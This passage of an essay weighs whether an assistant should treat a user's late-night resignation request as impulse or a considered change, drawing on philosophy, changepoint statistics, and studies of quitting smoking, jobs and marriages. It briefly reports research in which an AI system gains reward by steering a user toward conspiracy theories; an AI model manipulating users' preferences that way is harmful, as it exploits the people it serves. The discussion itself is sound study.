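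This is a difficulty for Bratman's no-regret condition when the choice is large enough, since Dana may have no regrets whichever path she takes. Some forecasts of gladness are still useful. A woman who leaves a violent marriage will be glad because she is safe, and she can give that reason before she goes. A forecast of lasting regret also deserves more attention than a forecast of gladness, because attachment usually reduces regret.

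### Giving each self a vote

Richard Pettigrew's proposal is to count all the selves. In his 2019 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a person facing a change in her own values should add up how her past, present and future selves value each option, after giving each self a weight:

value of an option = w₁ × past value + w₂ × present value + w₃ × future value

In the simplest version the weights add up to 1. The future value comes from the self that the option would produce, so staying and leaving bring in two different future Danas. Here are some invented scores out of 10:

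| Option | Past Dana | Present Dana, when calm | The Dana this option would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in nursing | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Enter the convent | 2 | 6 | 9 |

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, staying scores 6.9 and the convent 4.6. Changing only the weights, to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, gives staying 6.5 and the convent 7.4. If the present keeps its weight of 0.3, the convent scores higher whenever the past's weight is below about 0.21.

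Pettigrew also allows for doubt about who the future self will be. Suppose Dana has a 60 percent chance of becoming a nun who rates the life at 9 and a 40 percent chance of becoming one who rates it at 2. The expected future value falls to 6.2. Even with the second set of weights, the convent now scores only 5.7, so she should stay.

The obvious objection is that nothing determines how much weight each self should get. Most people favour their present and near-future selves and ignore their past ones. Meghan Sullivan argues against discounting any period merely because of when it falls, and David Boonin thinks that even the preferences of the dead count. Whoever sets the weights is also one of the selves being weighed, so the nurse would probably choose weights that favour nursing, and the nun would choose different ones.

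Paul also objects that the method treats Dana's future self as another member of a committee, when the difficulty is that she is supposed to be Dana, and that it assumes the scores share a scale. If the nun gives a 9 to the same contentment the nurse would have given a 7, the convent drops to 6.2 under the second set of weights and loses. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but whether any such comparison works is still unsettled.

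### Acting on values one does not yet have

Agnes Callard argues that people often work their way towards values they grasp only dimly, a process she calls aspiration. She rejects the picture of a single leap from one set of values to another. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what the connoisseur tastes. She has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason to pursue a good she expects to understand better later. She can therefore begin rationally without knowing what the end will be like. Callard thinks even parenthood fits this pattern, since the decision usually falls within a much longer effort to become a parent.

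Aspiration can be hard to recognize from outside. If Dana were slowly becoming religious, her chats might show an awkward question about the psalms in April, a cancelled weekend retreat and a complaint that prayer bores her. An assistant that averages over nine months of chats would find a nurse who likes her ward and has no settled interest in religion. That would be a fair description of what she has wanted so far, but it would miss what she is trying to become. Yet the same evidence could come from someone who dabbles and gives up, as many people do. Callard explains how a person can rationally pursue values she doesn't yet have, but doesn't offer observers a way to tell early on who will come to hold them.

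### Whose preferences should the assistant serve?

An assistant can use Dana's history as evidence of what she wants now, or it can give past Dana a vote. Using the history as evidence is sensible for an ordinary change of job. For a transformative choice, that evidence gets weaker just when the assistant is most likely to rely on it, and quoting it against her amounts to giving past Dana a vote. An assistant that judged the convent purely by its fit with her history would be giving past Dana a weight of 1 and present and future Dana weights of 0. In the example above, staying would then win by 8 to 2, although present Dana slightly prefers to go and the future nun would be happiest of all.

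Dana's past preferences may also be less definite than the record suggests. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, point out that people often construct preferences on the spot. In one experiment they describe, people who were first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend a professor's poetry reading saw it more positively than people who were first asked whether they would attend if paid $10. If Dana told the assistant that she loves her ward because it had asked what she loved about it, the question may have partly produced the remark.

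*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which preferences an AI system should serve when a person's preferences change. In one example, Alice tells her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some. The paper compares eight possible rules for such cases, and each fails in at least one simple example.

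Serving the user's preferences at each moment can reward the system for changing them. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores minus 100 points by his original standards, but it turns him into someone for whom each further exposure scores plus 100, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. Serving his final preferences is worse, because the system can ignore every objection along the way as long as Bob approves in the end, which is a form of Harman's problem that a machine could exploit.

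Relying on an old user history most closely resembles the rule of serving a person's initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will try to draw him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Learning his preferences again may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there.

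Three other rules try to limit the system's influence. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, another forbids any departure from that natural course, and the third looks only one step ahead. A further rule gives priority to one set of preferences, but someone then has to decide which set is right. The most cautious rule permits an action only if every self the person could become would like the result at least as much as if the system had done nothing. Since Dana the nurse and Dana the nun disagree, an assistant following this rule could do very little for her, and withholding a letter she has asked for is hardly neutral.

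Carroll and colleagues let a "cognitive state" include emotions as well as beliefs and preferences, which matters more for telling impulses from changes of mind than any of the eight rules. A furious Dana and a converted Dana are therefore the same kind of thing in the mathematics. They also show that changing the story around the same numbers can make an influence look welcome instead of sinister, so the formal structure may not identify the right rule. Their examples are deliberately tiny and assume that the system knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so real assistants have a harder task.

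In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate 1,000 users, each with an assistant that pulls them towards a running average of their past values. Each user has a position in a space of 60 value dimensions, and the values that would best suit their surroundings keep shifting. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a system like this, which learns only from history, gives no weight to the future selves in Pettigrew's sum.

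For steady change, they derive how far a user ends up behind:

lag = speed of change × (a + b) / (b × c)

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, b is the speed at which it updates its picture of the user, and c is the speed at which the user adapts unaided. Their default values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. With no pull, the user trails her surroundings by 20 times the distance they move in one step. With the default pull, she trails by 40 times that distance, or 24 times if the assistant updates five times as fast. After a sudden large shock, weakly anchored users recovered quickly, while strongly anchored users stayed stuck. The stuck users also kept using their assistants, because each assistant still agreed with its user.

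These results come from equations, not from human users, and the model is built on the assumption that moving with the surroundings is an improvement. It includes small random fluctuations but nothing like a night of rage, against which a slow average protects. In one step, the assistant's picture of Dana moves a tenth of the way towards her furious state if b is 0.1, and nine tenths of the way if b is 0.9. At the higher value, the assistant would still be acting on her anger at breakfast, after it had passed. But if she has really changed, the lower value leaves the assistant acting on preferences she no longer holds.

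Tomašev and colleagues suggest loosening the anchor and updating faster whenever a user's values fit her surroundings badly. A simulation can measure that misfit exactly, but nobody knows which values would fit Dana's surroundings.

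## How much can one out-of-character request prove?

An assistant that is slow to change its view of Dana will handle her 1 a.m. message well if the impulse passes by morning, and badly if she has made up her mind. Statisticians face the same choice when the newest number in a series is far from all the others. The number was an outlier if later ones return to the old pattern, but it marked a change point if they gather around a new level.

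### Two models of the same jump

Suppose each of Dana's messages could be scored from 0 to 10 for how much she wants to keep her job, and that her scores have stayed close to 7 for nine months but tonight's is 1. Let m be her usual score (7), J the jump (−6) and T tonight. Noise is the ordinary small variation from one message to the next.

- **Outlier:** the score is m + J + noise at time T, and m + noise at every other time.
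- **Change point:** the score is m + noise before T, and m + J + noise from T onwards.

The two models contain the same expression at time T, so tonight's score is equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is therefore 1. The models' predictions differ only from tomorrow onward.

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, also describe a temporary change, which shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Anger presumably wears off more like this than all at once. A factor of 0 gives the outlier, and a factor of 1 gives the lasting shift. They recommend 0.7 for detecting temporary changes. If Dana's mood faded at that rate each day, the models would predict these scores:

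| Model | Night of the row | Next day | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Temporary change | 1 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Change point | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fading mood and a lasting change still look fairly similar the next day, so a request repeated the next morning is weaker evidence of a change of mind than one repeated a week later.

Chen and Liu's procedure estimates the size of the jump under each model and picks the model whose estimate stands out most from the noise. When the jump comes at the last observation, all the estimates are equal, so Chen and Liu conclude that the jump's type is "impossible to empirically distinguish". A better model of Dana's ordinary evenings would not help, because the observations that could separate the explanations don't exist yet.

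The match with Dana's situation is loose. A six-month depression would lower her scores the whole time, whether or not she had thought anything through. A change point shows that something lasted, but lasting is only part of what makes a change of mind considered.

If the jump favours neither explanation, the assistant has to rely on base rates, side information such as what else Dana mentions, or later observations. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a related limit for AI memory systems that judge a contradiction only by its timing and the channel it came through.

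### How common is each kind of break?

*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that mixed outliers and change points in one series. Both events produced a random value between 0 and 100. A change point made that value the new average, while an outlier left the old average in place. Because both events draw their values in the same way, the odds between them after a jump are the ratio of their base rates. The simulation made both events equally common, at 0.1, 1 or 5 percent of observations, so the odds were even in all three settings.

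Contented nurses rarely decide to leave, but they also rarely demand a resignation letter in a rage and then drop the idea. Judging such a request means comparing how often each happens. Hospitals keep figures on resignations, but hardly anyone counts the letters that nurses ask for and never send.

One of the methods in the simulation was given the true base rates and averaged over the possible explanations. If the old average is 20 and a new value of 90 arrives, this method weights the two explanations equally and moves its estimate to about 55, which neither explanation supports. An assistant that averaged this way might suggest that Dana go part-time, which would be no use to her if she wants to leave or if she will want her old job back in the morning.

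After a large surprise, the method that Shinohara and colleagues propose holds back part of its response. It prepares a looser set of assumptions, then adopts or discards them depending on the next observation. In a simulation, it was more stable after outliers than the method given the base rates, but it was slower to follow real changes, even though the next observation always arrived.

### Watching for a change as it happens

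*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a standard way to use later observations. The method tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change point, and keeps a probability for every possible run length. When a new observation arrives, the method calculates how probable it was under each run length. Each run then either grows by one step or ends. The probability that it ends, called the hazard rate, is the base rate of change.

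For two of their data sets, Adams and MacKay assumed an average of one change per 250 observations. With one observation a day, that would mean about one change in Dana's nine months. Suppose tonight's message is 100 times more likely if a new run has begun than if the old one continues. That ratio is invented. The probability of a new run then rises from 0.4 percent to about 29 percent. If tomorrow's message is also 100 times more likely under a new run, the probability reaches 98 percent.

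But this calculation allows only for ordinary variation and lasting change, not for a single outlier, so two bad nights in a row are enough for it to indicate a lasting change. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the method with an outlier state that has its own prior probability. Somebody would have to supply that probability for Dana too.

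Just after a change point, the method's predictions become vaguer because it has little data about the new run. This feature would suit an assistant better. The assistant could stop relying on Dana's old enthusiasm for the ward without yet assuming that she wants to leave.

### Dana's case in odds

The calculation is easier to follow with only two explanations, a considered change of mind and an impulse. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that after a row like Dana's, at that hour, there is one considered change of mind for every four impulses. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, or 20 percent. Evidence changes them by a simple rule:

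new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The jump in Dana's wishes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. The prior odds already account for the row and the late hour, so the assistant would be counting the hour twice if it now held writing at 1 a.m. against her.

A week later Dana is calm and asks for the letter again. Suppose that 90 percent of people with a considered change of mind would do this, and 20 percent of people who had acted on an impulse. The ratio is 90/20 = 4.5, so the odds of a considered change become 4.5 to 4, and its probability rises to about 53 percent. A second calm repetition, independent of the first, would raise the odds to 20.25 to 4, a probability of about 83.5 percent.

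Evidence in the other direction can be stronger. If the assistant asks after a week and Dana no longer wants the letter, the same assumptions give a ratio of 10/80, and the probability falls to about 3 percent. Silence should count for much less, since she may have written the letter herself.

The prior matters as much as the repetition. Had the odds started at 1 to 1, one calm repetition would have taken the probability to 82 percent. Two people who agree completely about what a repetition is worth can therefore still disagree about Dana. (Whether real repetitions are worth anything like 4.5 is an empirical question, taken up in the next section.)

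### When repetitions share a cause

Multiplying by 4.5 twice is correct only if the repetitions are independent given each explanation. If Dana is acting on an impulse, the first repetition must not make the second more likely. This condition often fails. For example, she may work with the same manager every Wednesday and write to the assistant every Wednesday night. The assistant may also have prompted her by asking whether she still wants to resign.

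Suppose such a shared cause leads 60 percent of people acting on impulse to repeat the request each time, while the figure for considered changes stays at 90 percent. Each repetition then has a ratio of only 1.5. The probability of a considered change rises from 20 percent to about 27 percent after one repetition and 36 percent after two. Dana would have to repeat herself four times to pass even odds, when before one repetition was enough. If she merely pasted in last week's message, the ratio could be close to 1.

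Many weak signals can also mislead an assistant. If it treats each of thirty grumbles about the ward as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, odds of 1 to 4 rise to a probability of about 81 percent. If one broken lift caused all thirty, that figure is far too high. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this error. When a system revises a stored preference after every turn, and misleading turns keep pointing the same way, its confidence in the correct preference steadily falls even though the person hasn't changed.

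Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, examine a physical case in which several outliers share one cause. A probe measures the rock as it goes down a bore-hole, and its readings jump when it enters a new layer. But the probe also malfunctions for short periods, and each malfunction produces several very low readings. A common method, which minimises squared error, misclassifies these periods as new layers.

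Their remedy limits how much any single reading can count against the current pattern and adds a fixed penalty for each new change point. A new segment of n readings can improve the fit by at most n times the limit, so it is worth adding only if n is greater than the penalty divided by the limit. With their settings for the drilling data, this ratio is 17.5, so the method needs at least 18 readings to accept a new layer. In practice it detected most changes after 21 to 27 readings and the last one after 40. Raising the limit would shorten the delay but make the method more vulnerable to outliers.

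A drill produces thousands of readings, but Dana won't ask for a resignation letter twenty-one times. An assistant that required that many requests would never notice that she had changed her mind.

Fearnhead and Rigaill also point out that a cluster of strange readings is better evidence of a change when the readings are similar. If Dana asks to resign on Monday, to transfer on Tuesday and to sue the hospital on Wednesday, something is plainly wrong, but there is less evidence of a settled decision to leave than if she had asked to resign three times. Similar readings can still have a shared cause, though, and even their method will mistake a long enough cluster of similar outliers for a change.

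### The same surprise in two different worlds

People can respond sensibly to outliers and change points when they know which to expect. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) tested this with a video game in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*. Thirty-nine participants placed a shield on a circle to block shots from a hidden cannon in the middle. After each shot, they could move the shield towards where the shot had landed. The researchers calculated the learning rate by dividing the distance a participant moved the shield by the distance they had missed by, so someone who missed by 40 degrees and moved the shield 10 had a learning rate of 0.25.

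In the change-point condition, the cannon's aim stayed fixed except for a 0.14 probability on each trial that it would turn to a random new direction. In the oddball condition, the aim drifted slowly, and 14 percent of shots landed at random without affecting where later shots would go. A shot far from the shield should therefore raise learning in the change-point condition, because the old aim no longer matters, and lower it in the oddball condition, because the shot doesn't help predict the next one.

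Participants did roughly this, though some did it much better than others. Surprise had no consistent effect on learning across the two conditions combined, because it had opposite effects in each. The researchers also recorded the P300, a brain response that appears about a third of a second after an event. It was larger after both kinds of surprising shot. A stronger response went with more learning in the change-point condition and less in the oddball condition.

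*Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* (Li, Marble and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in 63 people who predicted colours. Their pupils widened after surprising colours in both conditions. After an oddball, there were signs that they widened again around the time of the next prediction, which the researchers interpret as people mentally returning to the earlier pattern.

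In both experiments, however, the researchers explained beforehand which kind of surprise to expect, and Nassar and colleagues even let participants practise with the cannon visible. Participants therefore didn't have to work out from one strange shot whether the cannon had turned. The assistant hasn't been told which kind of surprise to expect from Dana.

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, studied the harder case, in which people have to work out for themselves whether variation is random noise or a lasting change. Seventy people chose between two shapes whose wins and losses varied from trial to trial for both reasons. They learned faster when lasting changes were more frequent, as they should. More noise had no consistent effect on how fast they learned, though it should have slowed them down. When lasting changes were rare,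 more noise made them learn faster.

The researchers' explanation is that people estimate both kinds of variation too coarsely and mistake some of the noise for change. In their example, a driver stuck in heavy traffic should keep to the usual route if a lorry has broken down and consider another if roadworks have begun. Noise in every outcome is slightly different from a rare outlier, but the participants had sixty trials in each block to tell noise from real change, while the assistant has only one message from Dana.

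Lasting changes and noise both make individual outcomes more surprising. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* explains that lasting changes make neighbouring outcomes resemble each other, while noise makes them differ. More observations therefore help to tell the two apart, whereas a single outcome has no later one to compare it with.

### Why a long history doesn't settle it

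After nine months of friendly remarks about the ward, tonight's message is much more surprising than it would have been in Dana's first week. That history makes the message less likely to be ordinary variation, but it isn't evidence that she can't mean it.

The averaging method from Shinohara and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a long series has an average of 50, outliers and change points each make up 1 percent of observations, and a value of 75 arrives. If ordinary values typically vary by about 10 (one standard deviation), there is a 90 percent chance that the 75 is ordinary and about a 5 percent chance of each rare event. If they vary by only 5, the chance that it is ordinary drops to 0.15 percent, and the chance of each rare event rises to just under 50 percent. The more consistent history makes both a change point and an outlier likelier by the same factor of ten.

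A user's history can separate an impulse from a genuine change of mind if it contains earlier out-of-character requests or decisions. If Dana had asked for a resignation letter on three previous nights and dropped it each time, the assistant would have good reason to expect the same again. If she had twice left a job suddenly and been content with the decision a year later, it would have reason to expect a lasting change. A perfectly consistent history has no examples of either, so it helps very little in estimating which is more common for her.

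A selective history can be worse than an uninformative one. Fearnhead and Rigaill note that most analyses of the drilling data used a version with the outliers already removed. Anyone who estimated base rates from that version would conclude that the probe never malfunctions and that every jump is a new layer of rock.

An assistant's memory can lose outliers in the same way. The system that Zhang and colleagues propose sorts new evidence about a user into evidence that should change the stored profile, evidence that is still unresolved, and evidence to ignore, so it doesn't change the profile because of one bad evening. But it doesn't keep unresolved evidence permanently, and if only the profile survives, the assistant won't be able to tell Dana's fourth outburst from her first.

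Suppose Dana's full record, including the lost outbursts, would justify prior odds of 1 to 20 for a considered change. Even if a calm repetition still multiplies the odds by 4.5, the probability of a considered change rises to only 18 percent. The assistant, starting from odds of 1 to 4, would calculate 53 percent. If the missing part of the record instead contains a spring of job applications and long talks with her sister, the assistant's figure could just as easily be far too low.

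## Do time and repetition show that a decision is settled?

The calculation of Dana's odds assumed that a calm repetition of her request multiplies the odds of a considered change by 4.5. Nobody has measured the real figure, but studies of people who stopped smoking, left jobs or filed for divorce give some idea of how much evidence a delay or a second request provides.

### Do planned decisions last longer?

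Smoking is a convenient test because it is fairly easy to find out whether the decision held. West and Sohal (2006), in *"Catastrophic" pathways to smoking cessation*, found that unplanned attempts to quit were more likely to last than planned ones, although guidelines usually tell smokers to pick a date a week or two ahead and prepare for it. They asked 918 smokers in England who had tried to stop and 996 ex-smokers whether they had planned their latest attempt. Of the smokers, 48.6 percent had stopped as soon as they decided to. Among people whose attempt began between six months and five years before the survey, the odds of lasting at least six months were 2.6 times higher for unplanned attempts. If 20 percent of planned attempts succeeded, for instance, about 39 percent of unplanned ones would.

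West and Sohal suggest that smokers carry varying amounts of tension about their habit until something in their surroundings prompts them to change. Someone who then stops immediately may have changed more completely than someone who intends to stop next week. By this account, Dana's row could have triggered a change that had been building for months, and her hurry would count slightly in favour of the letter. But West told HealthDay, in *More Smokers Successfully Quit On a Whim*, that the result does not mean people should avoid planning.

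Later studies found a smaller difference or none. *To what extent do smokers make spontaneous quit attempts* (Cooper and colleagues, 2010) used repeated surveys of 3,022 smokers in four countries. Smokers who had seriously considered stopping beforehand did no better than those who acted on the spur of the moment. People who stopped on the day they decided did about as well as those who waited a week or more. Those who waited between one and six days relapsed more often, but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors.

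Garnett, Shahab and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Association Between Spontaneous Quit Attempts and Improved Smoking Cessation*, followed 2,018 smokers in England who tried to stop during a six-month follow-up. The odds of success were 1.31 times as high for spontaneous attempts as for planned ones. After adjustment the figure was 1.19, a difference that could be due to chance. Stopping abruptly seemed to be what mattered. Smokers who didn't cut down first had about three times the odds of success, and spontaneous quitters were more likely to stop this way. Lund and Lund (2022), in *Smoking cessation aids and strategies*, found much the same in Norway, with an odds ratio of 1.36 that fell to 1.30 after adjustment and was no longer statistically significant.

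Memory may account for part of the gap between these results and the original 2.6, because failed attempts to quit are much easier to forget than successful ones. Perski, West and Brown (2022), in *Estimated Failure to Report Unsuccessful Quit Attempts by Type of Cessation Aid*, asked 5,892 smokers when their latest failed attempt had begun and how long it had lasted. If people try to stop at a steady rate, short failures should be as common in the older months as in the past week, but they were much rarer. Perski and colleagues estimate that after three months, smokers fail to report 80 percent of unaided attempts that lasted between a day and a week.

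They did not compare planned with unplanned attempts, but a hypothetical example shows how forgetting could bias such a comparison. Suppose smokers make 1,000 planned and 1,000 unplanned attempts, and 100 of each succeed. If they forget half of the planned failures and four fifths of the unplanned ones, a survey will find 100 successes and 450 failures for planned attempts, and 100 successes and 180 failures for unplanned ones. The odds ratio is 2.5 in favor of unplanned attempts, although both kinds succeeded equally often.

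There is some reason to think that smokers forget failed unplanned attempts to quit more often than failed planned ones. *Effects of timing of initiation and planning on smoking cessation outcomes* (Borland, Balmford and Swift, 2013) points out that preparing for an attempt makes it longer and more memorable, even if it fails within days. Long-term ex-smokers may also forget the preparation and remember only the day they stopped. Both errors make unplanned attempts look more successful than they were.

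Borland and colleagues designed a randomised trial to get around this problem. They could not assign people to quit spontaneously, so they encouraged some users of an advice website to quit at once and gave some structured help with planning. Encouraging people to quit at once had no effect. The planning help raised the share who stayed off cigarettes for six months from 10.2 to 14.6 percent. So good planning can help a decision last, but the surveys give little reason to think that a lack of planning shows a decision won't last.

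### Sudden decisions with a long history

Part of the confusion comes from the word "unplanned". Borland and colleagues distinguish a decision made without any earlier thought from one carried out immediately. Dana's message at 1 a.m. shows only that she is acting immediately. She may be asking for the letter minutes after first thinking of resigning, or minutes after ending a year of indecision.

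For *Measured, opportunistic, unexpected and naïve quitting*, Smith, Carter and colleagues (2017) interviewed 37 Australians who had stopped smoking between six months and two years earlier. Many had stopped suddenly, but few had done so without having thought about it beforehand. One 58-year-old woman had bought a book about quitting and had been thinking about it for some time before she impulsively took a good opportunity to stop. Others had not meant to stop at all. A 38-year-old man said he had enjoyed smoking and hadn't wanted to give up until a health scare made him think he had cancer.

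Some lasting changes involve hardly any decision. Medbø, Melbye and Rudebeck (2011), in *I did not intend to stop*, interviewed 18 older Norwegians, 13 of whom had given up smoking. Nine of the 13 seemed to have stopped suddenly and without a plan. One woman had bronchitis twice in a row, found that cigarettes no longer tasted of anything, and had not smoked for four years, though she said she never decided to stop. An assistant that looked for deliberation before accepting her change would not have found any.

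Both sets of interviews are mostly with people who succeeded, so they can't show how often sudden decisions fail. Resigning is also harder to reverse than quitting smoking, so the fact that it lasted is weaker evidence that the person still wants it. A smoker who regrets stopping can buy a packet on the way home, so six months without cigarettes is fair evidence that he still wants to be a non-smoker, or at least wants that more than a cigarette. If Dana is still out of work six months after resigning, it may only be because the hospital has filled her post.

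### How people leave jobs

Maertz and Campion (2004), in *Profiles in Quitting*, sorted people by how they had left their most recent job. They asked 159 people who had left a job yes-or-no questions about whether they had planned to leave and whether they had another offer when they decided. In a follow-up survey, they asked about motives, including how negative people had felt about the job or the organisation, on a scale from 1 (no negative feelings) to 3.

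| Type of quitter | Advance plan | Other offer in hand | Number of people | Average negative feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | None | No | 41 | 2.27 |
| Comparison | None | Yes | 38 | 1.68 |
| Preplanned | Definite, for a set time or event | Either | 28 | 1.64 |
| Conditional | To leave if something uncertain happens | Either | 52 | 1.98 |

About a quarter of the people had left their jobs impulsively, and they had been angrier on average than those who compared jobs or planned a date. But many people with a plan were also angry, so anger at the time of leaving is a poor way to tell who had a plan.

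The conditional quitters are the hardest group for an assistant to judge. Most of them (45 of 52) were waiting for another job offer, but Maertz and Campion also describe an employee who resolves to leave if her supervisor ever speaks to her like that again, and who makes her final decision when it happens. If Dana had made the same resolution in June and her manager had just spoken to her that way again, she would be both furious and carrying out a plan, and her letter would look the same.

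"Impulsive" here means only that the person quit with neither a plan nor a job offer. Maertz and Campion note that the group probably includes some people who drift in and out of work without strong feelings about it. Neither time in the job nor the number of jobs previously left was related to the type of exit, so a count of Dana's past resignations would reveal little about this one. It would be more useful to know how she left those jobs and whether she was glad she did.

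Nobody in the study was asked whether they regretted quitting, though they had left almost three years earlier on average. Impulsive quitters were more likely than preplanned ones to say that someone could have prevented them from leaving. This suggests that their decisions were easier to change at the time, but some of them may be glad that nobody tried to stop them.

### Fast and slow answers

An assistant could also measure how long Dana takes to answer. If it asks whether she wants to give notice or leave at once, and she hesitates for a minute, psychologists have good reason to expect that in many cases her answer will be less reliable than a quick one, even though the delay might look like careful thought.

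In a standard account of quick choices, the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy impressions for and against each option until the balance reaches a limit on one side. A strong preference pushes the balance steadily in one direction, and the person answers soon. If the options are nearly equal, the balance wanders, so the answer comes late and could easily have been different. Let v be the strength of the preference and a the distance to each limit, which represents how cautious the person is. With the noise set to 1 and the balance starting in the middle,

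average time = (a / v) × tanh(a × v)

chance of choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and as v approaches 0 the average time approaches a². Some invented values show how speed and consistency are related:

| Strength of preference (v) | Caution (a) | Average time | Chance of giving the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
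| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 79% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 96% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 61% |

In the first three rows, caution is constant and slower answers are less consistent. In the last two, the preference is constant and the slower answer is more consistent because the person is being careful. Someone who sees only the response time cannot tell which case applies.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found some evidence of both moral change and noise. They showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients who differed in details such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past drinking, and asked who should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions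 over up to two weeks.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when the choice was difficult by their own standards and when they weighed many features of the patients. Slower responders were somewhat less stable, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty. But Keswani and colleagues found that some people changed their general way of weighing the patients as well as their individual answers. These least stable people answered faster than those who changed only their answers, perhaps because they deliberated less.

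These participants had no row with a manager between sessions, and some still reversed their choices. If Dana says on Monday that she would rather give notice and on Thursday that she would rather leave at once, she may just find it a close call. Keswani and colleagues also tried to work out why people changed. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had discovered what mattered to them or that they were tired. The researchers could not tell which from the choices alone, and they conclude that you have to ask people for their reasons.

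Kidney choices about strangers differ greatly from a decision to resign, and a two-week study of calm people would miss the effects of strong emotion. Anger can make a preference very strong for one night. In the model, this means v is high, so Dana answers instantly and gives the same answer every time the assistant asks before dawn. Her speed then reflects how much she wants to leave at that moment, and she may not want to leave at all by the weekend. A chat window also doesn't show whether she paused to think or to do something else.

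### What happens when people have to wait

A waiting period gives anger time to pass, which is why some governments require couples to wait before they can divorce. The results are harder to interpret than officials tend to suggest, because a couple who never finish the process may have changed their minds or just given up on the paperwork.

South Korean local courts began introducing a deliberation period for divorcing couples in 2004, and it later became national law. Guidance from Daejeon Family Court sets the wait at three months for couples with a minor or unborn child, and allows a shorter wait or an exemption. The local courts started at different times, so Lee (2013) could compare places that had the policy with places that did not. The policy significantly reduced the divorce rate but did not significantly affect how many couples filed.

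If the wait had mainly deterred couples, fewer would have filed. Filings did not fall, so the wait seems to have had its effect after couples filed.

A waiting period can also lower the number of divorces temporarily, just by postponing them. Suppose 100 couples file every month and all of them go through with it. If a three-month wait is introduced, there will be no divorces for three months, and then 100 a month again. If the number instead settles at 90, ten couples a month are dropping out. A lasting fall is therefore evidence that some couples never complete the divorce, but it can't show that those couples were glad to stay married, or even that they kept living together.

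China introduced a 30-day cooling-off period in January 2021 for couples who divorce by agreement. Either spouse can withdraw the application during those 30 days. Both must then return in person within another 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses. According to China Daily's *cooling off period cooling off divorce rates*, 3,096 couples applied in Wuhan that January, and 1,309 had completed their divorces by 5 March. The newspaper reported that the other 58 percent had decided against divorcing. The headline of The China Project's *Chinese divorce-seeking couples are choosing reconciliation after enduring 30-day "cooling-off" period* drew a similar conclusion from the same figures.

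The figures can't support this. A couple who applied in the last week of January had until late March to come back, so on 5 March some of the missing 58 percent still had time to divorce. Others may have wanted to divorce but had a spouse who withdrew or didn't turn up, either of which stops the process under the Chinese rule. Some may have gone to court instead, where the cooling-off period does not apply, and some may have separated without getting the certificate.

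A year later, officials in Chongqing made a similar claim. They said that more than 50,000 couples had decided against divorce during the waiting period, which contributed to a 44 percent fall in divorces (The Korea Times, *China divorce cooling-off rule*, 2022). Nationally, the Ministry of Civil Affairs registered about 3.7 million divorces in 2020, 2.1 million in 2021 and 2.6 million in 2024. This fall and partial recovery would fit with some couples having only postponed their divorce. But the pandemic and the shrinking number of marriages also affected these totals, and yearly counts don't follow individual couples. Researchers would have to interview the couples who never came back, preferably more than once, to learn whether they had dropped the decision, delayed it or been prevented from carrying it out.

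A burdensome waiting period also makes giving up weaker evidence of an impulse. In the calculation for Dana, 90 percent of people with a considered change of mind asked again after a week, as did 20 percent of people who had acted on impulse. Suppose that asking again now requires a form and an interview, which deter half of the people in each group who would otherwise have asked again, so the figures fall to 45 and 10 percent. Asking again is as strong a sign of a considered change of mind as before, because the ratio between the groups is still 4.5. But the ratio for giving up rises from 10/80 to 55/90. Starting from 20 percent, the probability that a person who gave up had a considered change of mind is about 13 percent with the burden, compared with about 3 percent without it.

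So the harder it is to come back, the less anyone can infer from the people who don't. An assistant that saves Dana's draft and lets her send it in the morning with one click would learn something if she deleted it. If it made her argue her case again from the beginning, her silence could mean that she had gone to write the letter somewhere else. (Some employers also let people withdraw a resignation made in anger, and courts have had to decide when they must.)

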